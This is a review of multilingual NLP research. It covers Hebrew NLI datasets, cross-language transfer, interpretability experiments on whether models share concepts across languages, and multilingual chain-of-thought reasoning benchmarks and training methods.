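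### Hebrew pairs from questions, summaries and paraphrases

Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, built HEntailment, a Hebrew NLI corpus, without translation or large-scale annotation. Hebrew had no NLI corpus of its own, but it had two question-answering datasets, two summarisation datasets and one paraphrase dataset, whose annotations already contain entailments. A passage entails the correct answer to a question about it, an article entails a faithful summary, and paraphrases entail each other. HEntailment has 173,460 pairs, 12,613 of them for testing. Every premise was written by a person in Hebrew, and the pairs for each label were constructed by a different method.

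- Entailment (75,344 pairs): a language model turns a question and its answer into one statement. Summaries and paraphrases serve as hypotheses without rewriting.
- Contradiction (30,467 pairs): a rule edits an entailed hypothesis, for example by swapping a person's name, changing a number or replacing an adjective with its opposite. Another language model discards edits that are ungrammatical or don't contradict the premise.
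- Neutral (67,649 pairs): the hypothesis comes from a different document. The program picks one whose vector is close to the premise's, so that the two are on similar topics, but not so close that one might entail the other.

The researchers also tested each editing rule for annotation artifacts. On one source, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis distinguished contradictions made by negating the verb from entailments 98% of the time, so they dropped that rule and five others. Hypothesis-only models trained on equal numbers of examples scored 0.42 on the finished corpus and 0.58 on HebNLI, a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI (chance is 0.33). By this measure, artifacts are weaker in the native corpus. Corpora whose hypotheses come directly from a language model can have much stronger artifacts. Keinan and Tsarfaty cite an experiment in which a model rewrote SNLI and hypothesis-only accuracy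 rose from 72% to between 86% and 96%.

The labels are still automatic, and some are doubtful. In one example, the premise is that inflation reached 66% in 1952, and the hypothesis labelled a contradiction is that it was 66% in 1949. Both could be true, so a strict reader would choose neutral. Two native speakers relabelled 315 test items without seeing the official labels. They agreed with 96% and 94% of the neutral labels but only 63% and 81% of the contradictions.

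### Training on one kind and testing on the other

Keinan and Tsarfaty then tested whether training on translated Hebrew helps with native Hebrew, and vice versa. They fine-tuned five encoders and six language models, repeating every run with three random seeds. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare contradictions count as much as the other labels.

Transfer from native data to the translated HebNLI depended on the source. Training on either question-answering set or on the paraphrases raised the language models' HebNLI scores by 0.06 to 0.08 on average. One summarisation set lowered them by 0.11, and training on all five sources together made almost no difference. Training on HebNLI itself added 0.20. The encoders transferred poorly, averaging between 0.28 and 0.41 on HebNLI after training on a single native source, not far from chance.

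The effect of switching from translated to native data depended on how good the model already was. The table shows each language model's average score over the five native test sets.

| Model | Before training | After training on HebNLI | Neutral items called contradictions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DictaLM 3.0, 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.56 | 6% → 30% |
| DictaLM 3.0, 24B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 14% → 30% |
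| Hebatron | 0.56 | 0.57 | 19% → 40% |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 0.72 | 0.46 | 2% → 75% |
| Qwen3.6, 27B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 3% → 67% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.84 | 0.55 | 3% → 59% |

The three strongest models lost 0.26 to 0.29, and the three weaker ones gained 0.01 to 0.19. The models started almost half a point apart but all finished between 0.46 and 0.57, as if the training had replaced their earlier behavior with the same new one. The strong models got worse mostly on neutral pairs, and their ability to tell entailments from contradictions dropped by only 0.02 to 0.11.

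Keinan and Tsarfaty suggest that the training changed how the models separate neutral from contradiction, but they didn't test this. The way MultiNLI was written is a plausible reason. Its workers wrote neutral sentences about the situation in the premise, usually by adding an unsupported detail. A HEntailment neutral comes from another document and may describe a different event. A model that has learned to assume that both sentences describe one event would call many such pairs contradictions, as it would with a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two native speakers nearly always chose neutral, so by their judgment the retrained models were wrong.

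If that explanation is right, the loss comes more from how the corpora define neutral than from the translated Hebrew. The two translated Hebrew sets don't transfer well to each other either. Training on LCHAIM, a translation of an English corpus with longer texts, lowered HebNLI scores by 0.03. A cleaner experiment would have Hebrew speakers write new pairs following MultiNLI's instructions. Artetxe and colleagues did something close to this in Spanish and found that translated training data neither clearly helped nor hurt on their native test.

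The study is also limited to one language, and its premises come mostly from Wikipedia and news. Gemma 4 31B, which had the largest loss, also filtered the contradictions, so its high starting score may be inflated. The neutral labels are disputed too. When Qwen3.6 relabelled the test set under the filter's instructions, it labelled only 51% of the neutral examples from one summarisation source as neutral and the rest as contradictions.

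### Comparable items or natural sentences

Keinan and Tsarfaty conclude that translated and native data can't stand in for each other. Their fine-tuning results support that. But before any fine-tuning, the six language models ranked in exactly the same order on the translated HebNLI and the native test sets, so the two kinds of data agree better for ranking models than the transfer results suggest. The six models differ greatly in strength, though, which makes them easy to rank consistently.

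Whether a translated or a native corpus is better depends on what a researcher wants to measure. Measuring the transfer gap requires parallel items. HEntailment has no English version, so Gemma's score of 0.84 can't show whether the model is worse in Hebrew than in English. *AmericasNLI* uses translated items for this reason. But a translated set leaves out much of what makes a language hard. Hebrew expresses in single words what English spreads over several, and Keinan and Tsarfaty argue that translations under-represent such forms. If the training data are also translated, a high score may partly reflect familiarity with translated text.

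*CamSpokenNLI* (Ebika, 2026) keeps some of both advantages. The corpus covers Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, a mixture of French, English and Pidgin. Ebika, a native speaker of both, took 114 everyday scenarios and expressed each one separately in each variety. For example, a power cut in Molyko is "light no de molyko" in Pidgin and "la light est off à Molyko" in Camfranglais. Paired items have the same meaning and label, but their premises share only about 8% of their words.

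After training on about 90 items, XLM-R reached 44.7% in Pidgin and 46.2% in Camfranglais, not reliably better than a hypothesis-only model. Training in one variety and testing in the other gave 40% to 46%. Scores rose to between 60% and 64% when the training data included the counterparts of the test items, so parallel items can leak answers even when their wording differs. The corpus is too small to rank models, with 114 items all written and labeled by one author. Several writers could use the same method for a few thousand scenarios.

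## What the inside of the models shows

A model that labels an XNLI item correctly in both English and Thai may be running one process on the meaning the two versions share, or it may have learned the task separately for each language. Comparing answers can't distinguish these possibilities, because separate procedures can get the same items right. Researchers have therefore begun to examine and alter the computation between input and output. This requires access to a model's weights and activations, so they work with open models, most of them small by 2026 standards.

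### Reading, patching and tracing

A language model turns each subword into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. After the last layer, the model scores the vector against a stored vector for every subword in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next subword. Researchers have four main ways of finding out what happens in the layers.

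- **Reading out a middle layer.** The logit lens applies the final scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives the word the model would produce if it stopped there.
- **Patching.** A researcher runs the model on two texts, copies a vector from the first run into the second and checks whether the answer changes. The logit lens only gives a reading, while patching tests whether the model uses the vector.
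- **Sparse features.** A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each vector as a sum of a few patterns from a list of thousands. One pattern, or feature, might be active only near negation words.
- **Circuit tracing.** Starting from the answer, a researcher works backwards to find which features contributed to it and which earlier features activated those.

### English in the middle layers

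In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, *fleur*, to translate. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the readings went through three phases.

| Layers | What the logit lens finds |
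|---|---|
| 1–40 | No word stands out |
| 41–70 | The English word, "flower", is the most probable |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word, 花, takes over |

The same thing happened when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. Wendler and colleagues interpret the phases as the model processing the input language, working with concepts, and then putting the result into the output language.

The dispute is about the middle stage. It might seem that Llama 2 translates into English, but Wendler and colleagues argue that it works with concepts that merely lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. A simplified version of their sketch shows how this could happen. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for language (positive for English, negative for Chinese) and the second for the concept of a flower:

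flower = (1, 2)
花 = (−1, 2)

A middle-layer vector of (0.5, 3) is mostly about flowers and only slightly on the English side. Its score is 0.5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 6.5 for "flower" and 0.5 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 5.5 for 花. Probabilities grow exponentially with scores, so "flower" is e^1, or about 2.7, times as probable as 花. The logit lens therefore gives the English word even though the vector mostly represents the concept of a flower. Wendler and colleagues also found that middle-layer vectors mostly point in directions with little effect on the next word, so the lens misses much of what the vectors contain.

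Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to measure the share of words whose English equivalent appeared in the middle layers. In Mandarin, the share was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, which they count as an English-only model, and 41% for Aya 23 35B, which covers 23 languages. Mixtral 8x22B (69%) and Llama 3.1 70B (55%) fell in between. In Llama and Aya, English equivalents appeared often for nouns and verbs but rarely for articles and prepositions.

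Schut and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a vector for a topic to the model's middle layers to push its text towards that topic. Topic vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the output language, even when the output was French or Mandarin. They argue that the vector's language shouldn't matter if the model's internal space were neutral between languages. This is a fair argument against perfect neutrality, but a shared space that leans towards English would give the same result. English vectors might also work better because models trained mostly on English represent English words more cleanly.

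### Moving a concept from one language to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether Llama 2 7B stores a concept separately from its language. One prompt asked the model to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the other asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

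| Layer copied | What the model then produces |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| After 16 | "Book" in Italian |

Llama 2 therefore determines the output language a few layers before the concept. When Dumas and colleagues instead copied the vectors for the word being translated, starting at any layer up to 15, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

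This result still allows for two designs. The model might hold a concept of a book that belongs to no language, or it might hold a German version and know how to turn German concepts into Chinese words. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in five input languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

average = concept + average of the language parts

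and the concept survives. If concept and language are entangled, the average should be a muddle of five different things. In fact, the correct Chinese word became *more* probable with the averaged vector than with a vector from a single prompt. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Qwen 1.5 7B, but tested only simple concepts, about 40 of them in the first experiment.

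The sum is only an approximation. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) measured how well it describes single words in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. The concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation between vectors, the language for 25.7%, and the particular combination of concept and language for the remaining 29.6%. When each word was placed in the same English sentence, the language share fell to 3.8%, but the combination's share stayed at about 30%. NLLB-200 was trained on translations, which should favour shared vectors more than training on raw text does.

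In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) studied when this sharing develops by repeating the averaging experiment with 398 nouns on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B from different points in its training. To make the model write the French word for "mill", for example, they might average vectors from Spanish–Chinese and Polish–Russian prompts. They left English and both languages of the translation being altered out of the averaged prompts, leaving 42 source pairs for French-to-English translation.

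For most language pairs, the patched model was about as accurate as the ordinary one, or more accurate, from early in training. This is evidence against the idea that a model first learns each language separately and merges them later. Languages with a larger share of the training text connected better to the shared space. Patching helped most when the output was English (about half the text for most of training), less for Chinese (3–4%) and least for Russian (2–3%).

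Körner and colleagues also checked the outputs by hand and found that some of the apparent improvement was a change of word sense. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model sometimes answered "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". Patching in the average across languages corrected this, because the ambiguity exists only in some of them. The improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may partly have the same cause, so it is stronger evidence that the model can use the average than that averaging improves its grasp of the concept.

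One of their control experiments bears on the English dispute. They patched in vectors from a task that only copied English words. These vectors worked best at first when the output was English, but when it was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the averages from other languages, and sometimes worse. If the middle stage were English, the English vectors should have had an advantage for those outputs too.

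### Shared features without any English

The most direct test of whether the shared stage depends on English is to train a model without English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained a further model on only the other four languages, in equal amounts.

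They examined these models with cross-layer transcoders, which imitate part of each layer's computation using sparse features. A feature found at one layer can contribute to every later layer, which makes circuits easier to trace. They then measured how evenly each feature is active across the languages:

score = −(sum over languages of p × log p) / log 5

Here p is the share of the feature's activity in a given language. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

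In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues also found the pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in models with only four layers.

A shared middle stage therefore doesn't require English. But the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in training increased. Together with the contrast between Gemma and Aya, this suggests that multilingual models generally share a middle stage, and that its lean towards English depends on the training mix. That answers most of the dispute, although nobody has checked by training a large model without English.

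In the last layers, a few features were active on at least half of the words in a single language. Turning these off and adding those of another language made the word in that language much more likely, though getting exactly the right word usually took further changes.

These experiments also help explain why a model that shares its middle layers across languages can still do worse in Arabic. The tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned models on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features changed most in the last layers. The weaknesses seem to lie mainly in these first and last layers, where the model processes input and produces output. This agrees with the finding by Artetxe and colleagues that XLM-R lost more accuracy from having learned some languages less well than from poor alignment between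 languages.

Counting shared features can overstate how much models share across languages, though. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. In each model, 22 features were active in all four language combinations used in the search, one of which did not involve English. But when the researchers doubled each feature's activity or set it to zero, only one feature per model consistently improved translations when doubled and damaged them when zeroed. The other 21 had little effect. The entropy score that Harrasse and colleagues used also measures activity rather than effects, so it may overstate how much of the computation languages share.

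### Grammar that languages partly share

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) tested one grammatical operation, subject-verb agreement, in 29 languages and five model families. Each prompt, like an entry in a conjugation table, gave an infinitive and a pronoun, such as "he", and the model had to supply the right verb form, such as "speaks".

They ran each prompt with two pronouns and copied the output of one attention head, a unit that moves information between words, from one run to the other. The measure was how much of the preference for the correct form the copying restored:

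recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the preference is 5 with the right pronoun, −3 with the wrong one and −1 after copying one head's output, that head recovers (−1 + 3) / (5 + 3), or a quarter, of the difference. Gidi and colleagues repeated this for every head to map the ones that matter, then compared the maps of different languages within the same model.

Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation between maps was 0.59, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. This average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the forms compared, and individual pairs of languages varied far more. Maps from these 24 languages were much less similar to maps from Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs stay the same. English present-tense verbs mostly change only after "he", "she" or "it", and in all six models English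 resembled the other conjugating languages more in those cases than in the rest.

A figure of 0.59 suggests partial sharing, with substantial differences between languages. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly, and they used conjugation tables rather than ordinary sentences, so different heads may matter in running text.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used full sentences, such as "The men near the cabinet are", in up to fifteen languages. They trained a program to find a single direction in a model's vectors that controls, for example, whether the verb is singular or plural. Changing the vectors along that direction also had a clear effect in other languages, for verb agreement, the gender of pronouns and questions inside sentences ("I know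 what she saw"). The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax. K and colleagues found a similar pattern in encoders, where English in disguise transferred better to Spanish than to Hindi.

Negation matters more for NLI, since "not" often decides between entailment and contradiction. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They subtracted each positive sentence's vector from that of its negative counterpart and averaged the differences over 150 pairs. Adding this average while a model translates should insert a negation, and subtracting it should remove one.

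It did so in six open models. In the three strongest, a direction computed from English alone added a negation to French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences in 93% to 100% of cases and removed one in 88% to 99%. Random directions almost never did this. The directions computed from different languages were similar but not identical, with cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82. Llama 3.1 8B was less reliable. On longer, more natural Vietnamese sentences, the English direction added a negation only 58% of the time.

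These models seem to represent something closer to negation itself than to a list of negation words. For 44 of the Chinese sentences, the English translation expressed the negation without "not", for example with "unwilling". Subtracting the direction still reversed the meaning in 68% of these sentences.

### Language-specific neurons and XNLI

A model with shared middle layers could still rely too heavily on parts that serve only one language. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) hypothesizes that transfer is limited and answers are inconsistent because large models work in separate language spaces instead of the shared one. On the other hand, strengthening neurons specific to Hindi might improve a model's Hindi if those neurons hold what it knows about the language.

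Mondal and colleagues tested the second idea on XNLI, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B after fine-tuning on English. They applied the same entropy formula to Wikipedia text in 16 languages to find neurons that are active mainly in one language. They also tried a second method, which selected mostly different neurons. While the models labelled XNLI items, the researchers replaced the activity of the target language's neurons with an average value, a high one, a low one or zero. The two selection methods and four replacement values give eight altered versions of each score.

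| XNLI accuracy (%) | Unaltered | Best of eight | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 66.3 |
| Mistral Nemo, Urdu | 66.8 | 67.0 | 61.3 |

Only 7 of the 48 alterations raised a score, and none by more than 0.6 points. Fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons, the attention layers and the classifier didn't help either, giving about the same results as fine-tuning neurons chosen at random.

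Mondal and colleagues think that these neurons do several jobs at once, so overwriting them also destroys information the task needs. The neurons seem to matter less for NLI than for producing text, since setting them to zero made the models clearly worse at predicting text in the language concerned but changed XNLI accuracy by at most 1.6 points. This fits the experiments by Harrasse and colleagues, in which language-specific features mostly served to choose the output language, because an NLI label doesn't require the model to write Hindi. But giving a neuron the same value for every sentence is a crude intervention, and its failure doesn't show that the rest of the network is shared.

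### From words to inference

Patching can rule out two separate processes, at least in the cases researchers have tried, while accuracy scores cannot. If a model writes "book" in Chinese after receiving a vector averaged over other languages, it must be using something those languages share. This supports the first claim in the shared-meaning account, that a model gives similar vectors to words and sentences with the same meaning.

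The second claim, that one inference procedure works on those vectors, remains almost untested. Apart from the neuron experiment, the causal studies concern single nouns, verb forms, pronouns, questions inside sentences and negation during translation, and none of them patches a premise or a hypothesis. An experiment could add the negation direction to a French premise and check whether the label changes from entailment to contradiction, as it would for the English pair. It could also copy the vector that determines the label from a Thai item into a French one with a different label. If the French answer changed to match the Thai label, the two languages would share at least the last steps of the judgement.

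Even then, the shared procedure might be a poor one. XLM-R learned a word-overlap rule in English and applied it to Chinese pairs, and patching would probably find that rule in the same place in both languages. These results also may not apply to XLM-R, because most of the models here are GPT-style, and GPT-style models and models like XLM-R behaved very differently when researchers removed their shared strings.

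## Multi-step reasoning in different languages

An NLI item calls for a single judgement, but longer problems require a model to work out intermediate results and build on them. Most language models now write out these steps as a chain of thought before they answer, and the chain can be in a different language from the question. A high XNLI score therefore does not show whether a model can reason correctly through many steps when the question is in Swahili, or whether it can do so when the reasoning itself is in Swahili.

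### From MGSM to harder mathematics

The standard test has been MGSM, the 250 translated school math problems whose errors and faulty scoring explained most of GPT-5's gap in French. One problem, as corrected by Peter and colleagues, reads roughly as follows: Four years ago, Adrien earned $40,000 and Lylah earned 30% less. Both salaries have since risen by 40%. How much do the two earn together now?

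40,000 × 0.7 = 28,000
28,000 × 1.4 = 39,200
40,000 × 1.4 = 56,000
39,200 + 56,000 = 95,200

A model is very unlikely to guess 95,200 by luck, so label cues like those in NLI are not a concern here. But one phrase can change the answer. In the original English, Adrien earned 30% more than Lylah, which gives about $99,077, yet the official answer was $95,200.

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced the MGSM test and concluded that large models could reason in several steps even in languages that supply less than 0.01% of their training text. PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, averaged 55% on it. On the corrected questions, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 vary by at most two points across eleven languages, and none does best in English. The test is now too easy to show a gap between languages in strong models, and some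 of them may have seen the questions in training.

Harder tests have followed. PolyMath, from 2025, has 500 problems per language at four levels, from school exercises to olympiad problems. Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAMATH*, extended it to 18 languages with less text, including Odia, Tatar and Upper Sorbian, and had native speakers check the translations. They tested 27 models with a score that counts each level twice as much as the one below:

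score = (low + 2 × medium + 4 × high + 8 × top) / 15

On average, models scored 2.15 points lower in the new languages than in four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish and 4.86 for Chuvash and Amharic. But scores were very low in all the languages. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2% in the high-resource languages and 15.7% in the new ones. Hämmerl and colleagues had limited each response to 2,000 tokens, and human readers found that models often reached the limit before finishing. This probably hides some of the gap, since a model that can't finish in English already scores low there, and its score can't fall much further in Chuvash.

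### Question, chain of thought and answer

A multi-step reasoning test involves the language of the question, the language of the reasoning and the language of the answer, and most benchmarks fix only the first. Given a Swahili question, a typical open model reasons in English and then answers in Swahili. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) call this English-pivoted reasoning, and they use the term native reasoning when the chain of thought is also in Swahili.

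The language of the answer matters least in mathematics, where the answer is a number. When Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, took the number from the chain of thought instead of the final reply, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on PolyMath's easiest level stayed at 81.1%. But the way a model writes the number can greatly affect its score. Gemma 3 27B often answered MGSM's Bengali questions in Bengali numerals, which the usual scoring program couldn't read. A better program raised its score from 45.2% to 86.4%.

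### Making a model reason in the user's language

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried two ways of getting eight open models to reason in the language of the question. One adds an instruction to do so. The other starts the chain of thought with a short sentence in that language and lets the model continue. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions.

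| Qwen3-14B (%) | English | French | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with instruction | 77 | 72 | 69 | 69 | 48 | 42 |
| Chain in the question's language | 96 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Accuracy with opening sentence | 71 | 64 | 62 | 52 | 24 | 20 |
| Chain in the question's language | 96 | 94 | 98 | 91 | 96 | 91 |

The instruction had almost no effect on the chain of thought. The opening sentence did switch its language, but accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba halved, to roughly the level of guessing among four options. Accuracy also fell by 6 points in English, where the language of the chain didn't change, so some of the loss must come from the method. The losses in French and Korean, 8 and 7 points, are hardly larger. The effect also depends on the model. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 rose from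 73% to 75% in French when its chain switched to French.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how consistently models answer across languages, using the same ratio as *MultiLoKo* (right in both over right in at least one). Pairs of Indo-European languages were significantly more consistent than pairs with only one Indo-European member. They interpret this as a sign that models reason similarly in related languages, but it may partly reflect higher accuracy in those languages. If a model's errors in two languages are unrelated, its consistency is 67% (0.64 / 0.96) when it is right 80% of the time in both, but 36% (0.32 / 0.88) when it is right 80% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

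### Exchanging the middle layers

Forcing a model to reason in Swahili tests it on something it has had little training in. Lasbordes and colleagues investigated in four steps how large the drop in performance would be if the model were properly trained first.

1. They took about 500,000 English training examples, mostly mathematics and code, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer. Gemma 3 27B translated them into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili.
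2. For each of these languages, they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base. Both saw questions and answers in the language, but one saw native chains of thought and the other English ones. Each copy trained on 10 to 11 billion tokens.
3. They trained another copy entirely in English.
4. They tested every copy on the corrected MGSM, general knowledge, graduate-level science, programming, and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

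| Average accuracy on the five tests (%) | French | German | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chain of thought | 75.0 | 75.7 | 74.3 | 73.9 | 70.5 |
| Native chain of thought | 72.4 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 67.0 |
| Native, with English middle layers | 74.7 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 69.1 |

The gap between the first two rows is 1.9 to 3.5 points. Most of it comes from the AIME problems, where native reasoning lowered scores by 5 to 7.5 points in four languages and by 12 in Swahili. Even these gaps are much smaller than the French gap of about 17 points that Barua and colleagues found on AIME, using the same base model and far less training data. The model trained only in English scored 38.0% in Swahili, and either kind of Swahili training nearly doubled that.

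To find out where the languages differ inside the model, Lasbordes and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from each trained copy's weights, layer by layer. The difference gives the direction in which training moved each layer. In layers 13 to 22 of the 36, the directions for different languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was low in the first and last layers.

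They then replaced ten consecutive layers of the French copy with the same layers from the English copy, trying different positions and doing no further training. The chain of thought stayed in French when the replaced layers were all within layers 0 to 22, but replacing later layers made the model abandon French. Accuracy improved materially only when the replacement included the middle layers. Lasbordes and colleagues chose layers 13 to 22 for every language except Chinese. For Chinese, they stopped at layer 20 because replacing layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the chains switch back to English partway through.

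The share of the gap that the exchange recovers is

(exchanged − native) / (English chain − native)

Using unrounded figures, the exchange recovered (74.74 − 72.36) / (75.04 − 72.36), or 89%, of the gap for French. It recovered 83% for German, 60% for Swahili and 27% for Chinese, and in Spanish the exchanged model slightly outperformed the one that reasons in English. These averages slightly overstate the method's benefit, because much of the gain came from school mathematics and programming. On the AIME problems, the exchange recovered about half of the French gap and about a fifth of the Swahili one.

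In one control experiment, the French model received its middle layers from the copy trained on German or Chinese chains of thought, and its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original 72.4%. We would expect this if those layers do much the same job in every language, and it extends the evidence from single words and verb forms to multi-step reasoning. A further control that inserted the base model's original middle layers would make the evidence stronger, because all the copies started from that model and may have changed little since.

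The study covers only one small model and six languages, though Lasbordes and colleagues got similar results for French when they repeated the experiment on SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. The native chains of thought were also machine translations, and better ones would probably shrink the gap further.

### Training in one language, gains in others

Reinforcement learning needs only answers that a program can check, not a written chain of thought for every example. In GRPO, a common method, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to nine open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The problems were 62 kinds of puzzles that a program can generate in many languages and at any difficulty. A correct answer earned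 one point, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for a chain of thought in the desired language.

The next table shows the average rise in accuracy across the models when the training puzzles were in one language and the test puzzles in another. No model in the study was trained on Korean.

| Gain in points, by training language | English | French | Bengali | Swahili | Korean |
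|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 23.5 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 22.8 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| Bengali | 21.9 | 21.8 | 30.7 | 19.9 | 25.8 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 32.2 | 20.4 |

Most of the gain carries over to other languages. But the models in this table received their language reward for reasoning in *English*, whatever the language of the puzzle, so the skill that transferred was largely that of solving puzzles in English. Swahili training raised scores on Swahili puzzles by at least 12 points more than training in any other language shown, probably because the models learned to read Swahili puzzles better. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the puzzles' stock wording, since the gains were much smaller on kinds of puzzle that the models hadn't practised. On those, for instance, English training added 9.1 points in English and 5.9 in Swahili.

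When Dobler and colleagues rewarded native reasoning instead, models scored 1.3 to 4.1 points lower on average in the languages they had trained on, close to the range Lasbordes and colleagues reported. Scores fell more in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or Chinese. Some combinations of model and training language also caused large drops on other tasks or in other languages, so an average over many languages can hide a large drop in one of them.

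*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gradually shifts a model's reasoning from English to the user's language. The method first trains the model on reasoning chains in which 30% of the steps are translated. Reinforcement learning then rewards chains with at least 10% of their steps in the user's language, and this threshold rises towards 95% as the model meets it. On competition-style mathematics in five languages, Qwen3-8B averaged about 38% with this method, against 40% when the only reward was for correct answers and the model reasoned mostly in English. Rewarding the user's language from the start gave about 32%.

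Models can also be trained without an answer key, by rewarding answers that agree across languages. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, had models translate 1,000 English school problems into other languages and answer each version 32 times. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its share of all the answers to that problem, across all languages. If 75% of the answers are "12" and 25% are "15", an answer of 12 receives log 0.75, or −0.29, and 15 receives −1.39, so training pushes the model towards the majority answer in every language.

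Average MGSM accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It also rose in languages left out of training. The method can't help where a model has very little ability in the language, and the middle-sized model got slightly worse in Swahili. Some of the improvement may not be in reasoning. Before training, the largest model scored 75.2% in Spanish but only 44.0% in Russian, which is strange given how much text exists in both languages. One possible cause is that some answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

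### Facts in two languages

In all of these tests, each problem is written entirely in one language. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) instead uses questions whose facts are spread over documents in different languages. One question asks which government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one gives her position, chief of protocol. Meng and colleagues discarded every question that the models could answer with one of the documents missing. The remaining questions were in English, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

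The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Gemma 3 27B averaged 44.9 when both documents were in the question's language, 45.2 when only the first was in another language, and 42.1 when only the second was. Other models lost far more when the second document was in another language, up to 13.4 points for Aya Expanse 8B. The second document contains the answer, so a model often has to translate what it finds, and it loses points if it replies in the wrong language or words the translation differently. But the researchers classified most of the added errors as other kinds. With English questions, the loss from mixing languages grew with the length of the chain, from 5.3 points for two documents to 9.6 for four.

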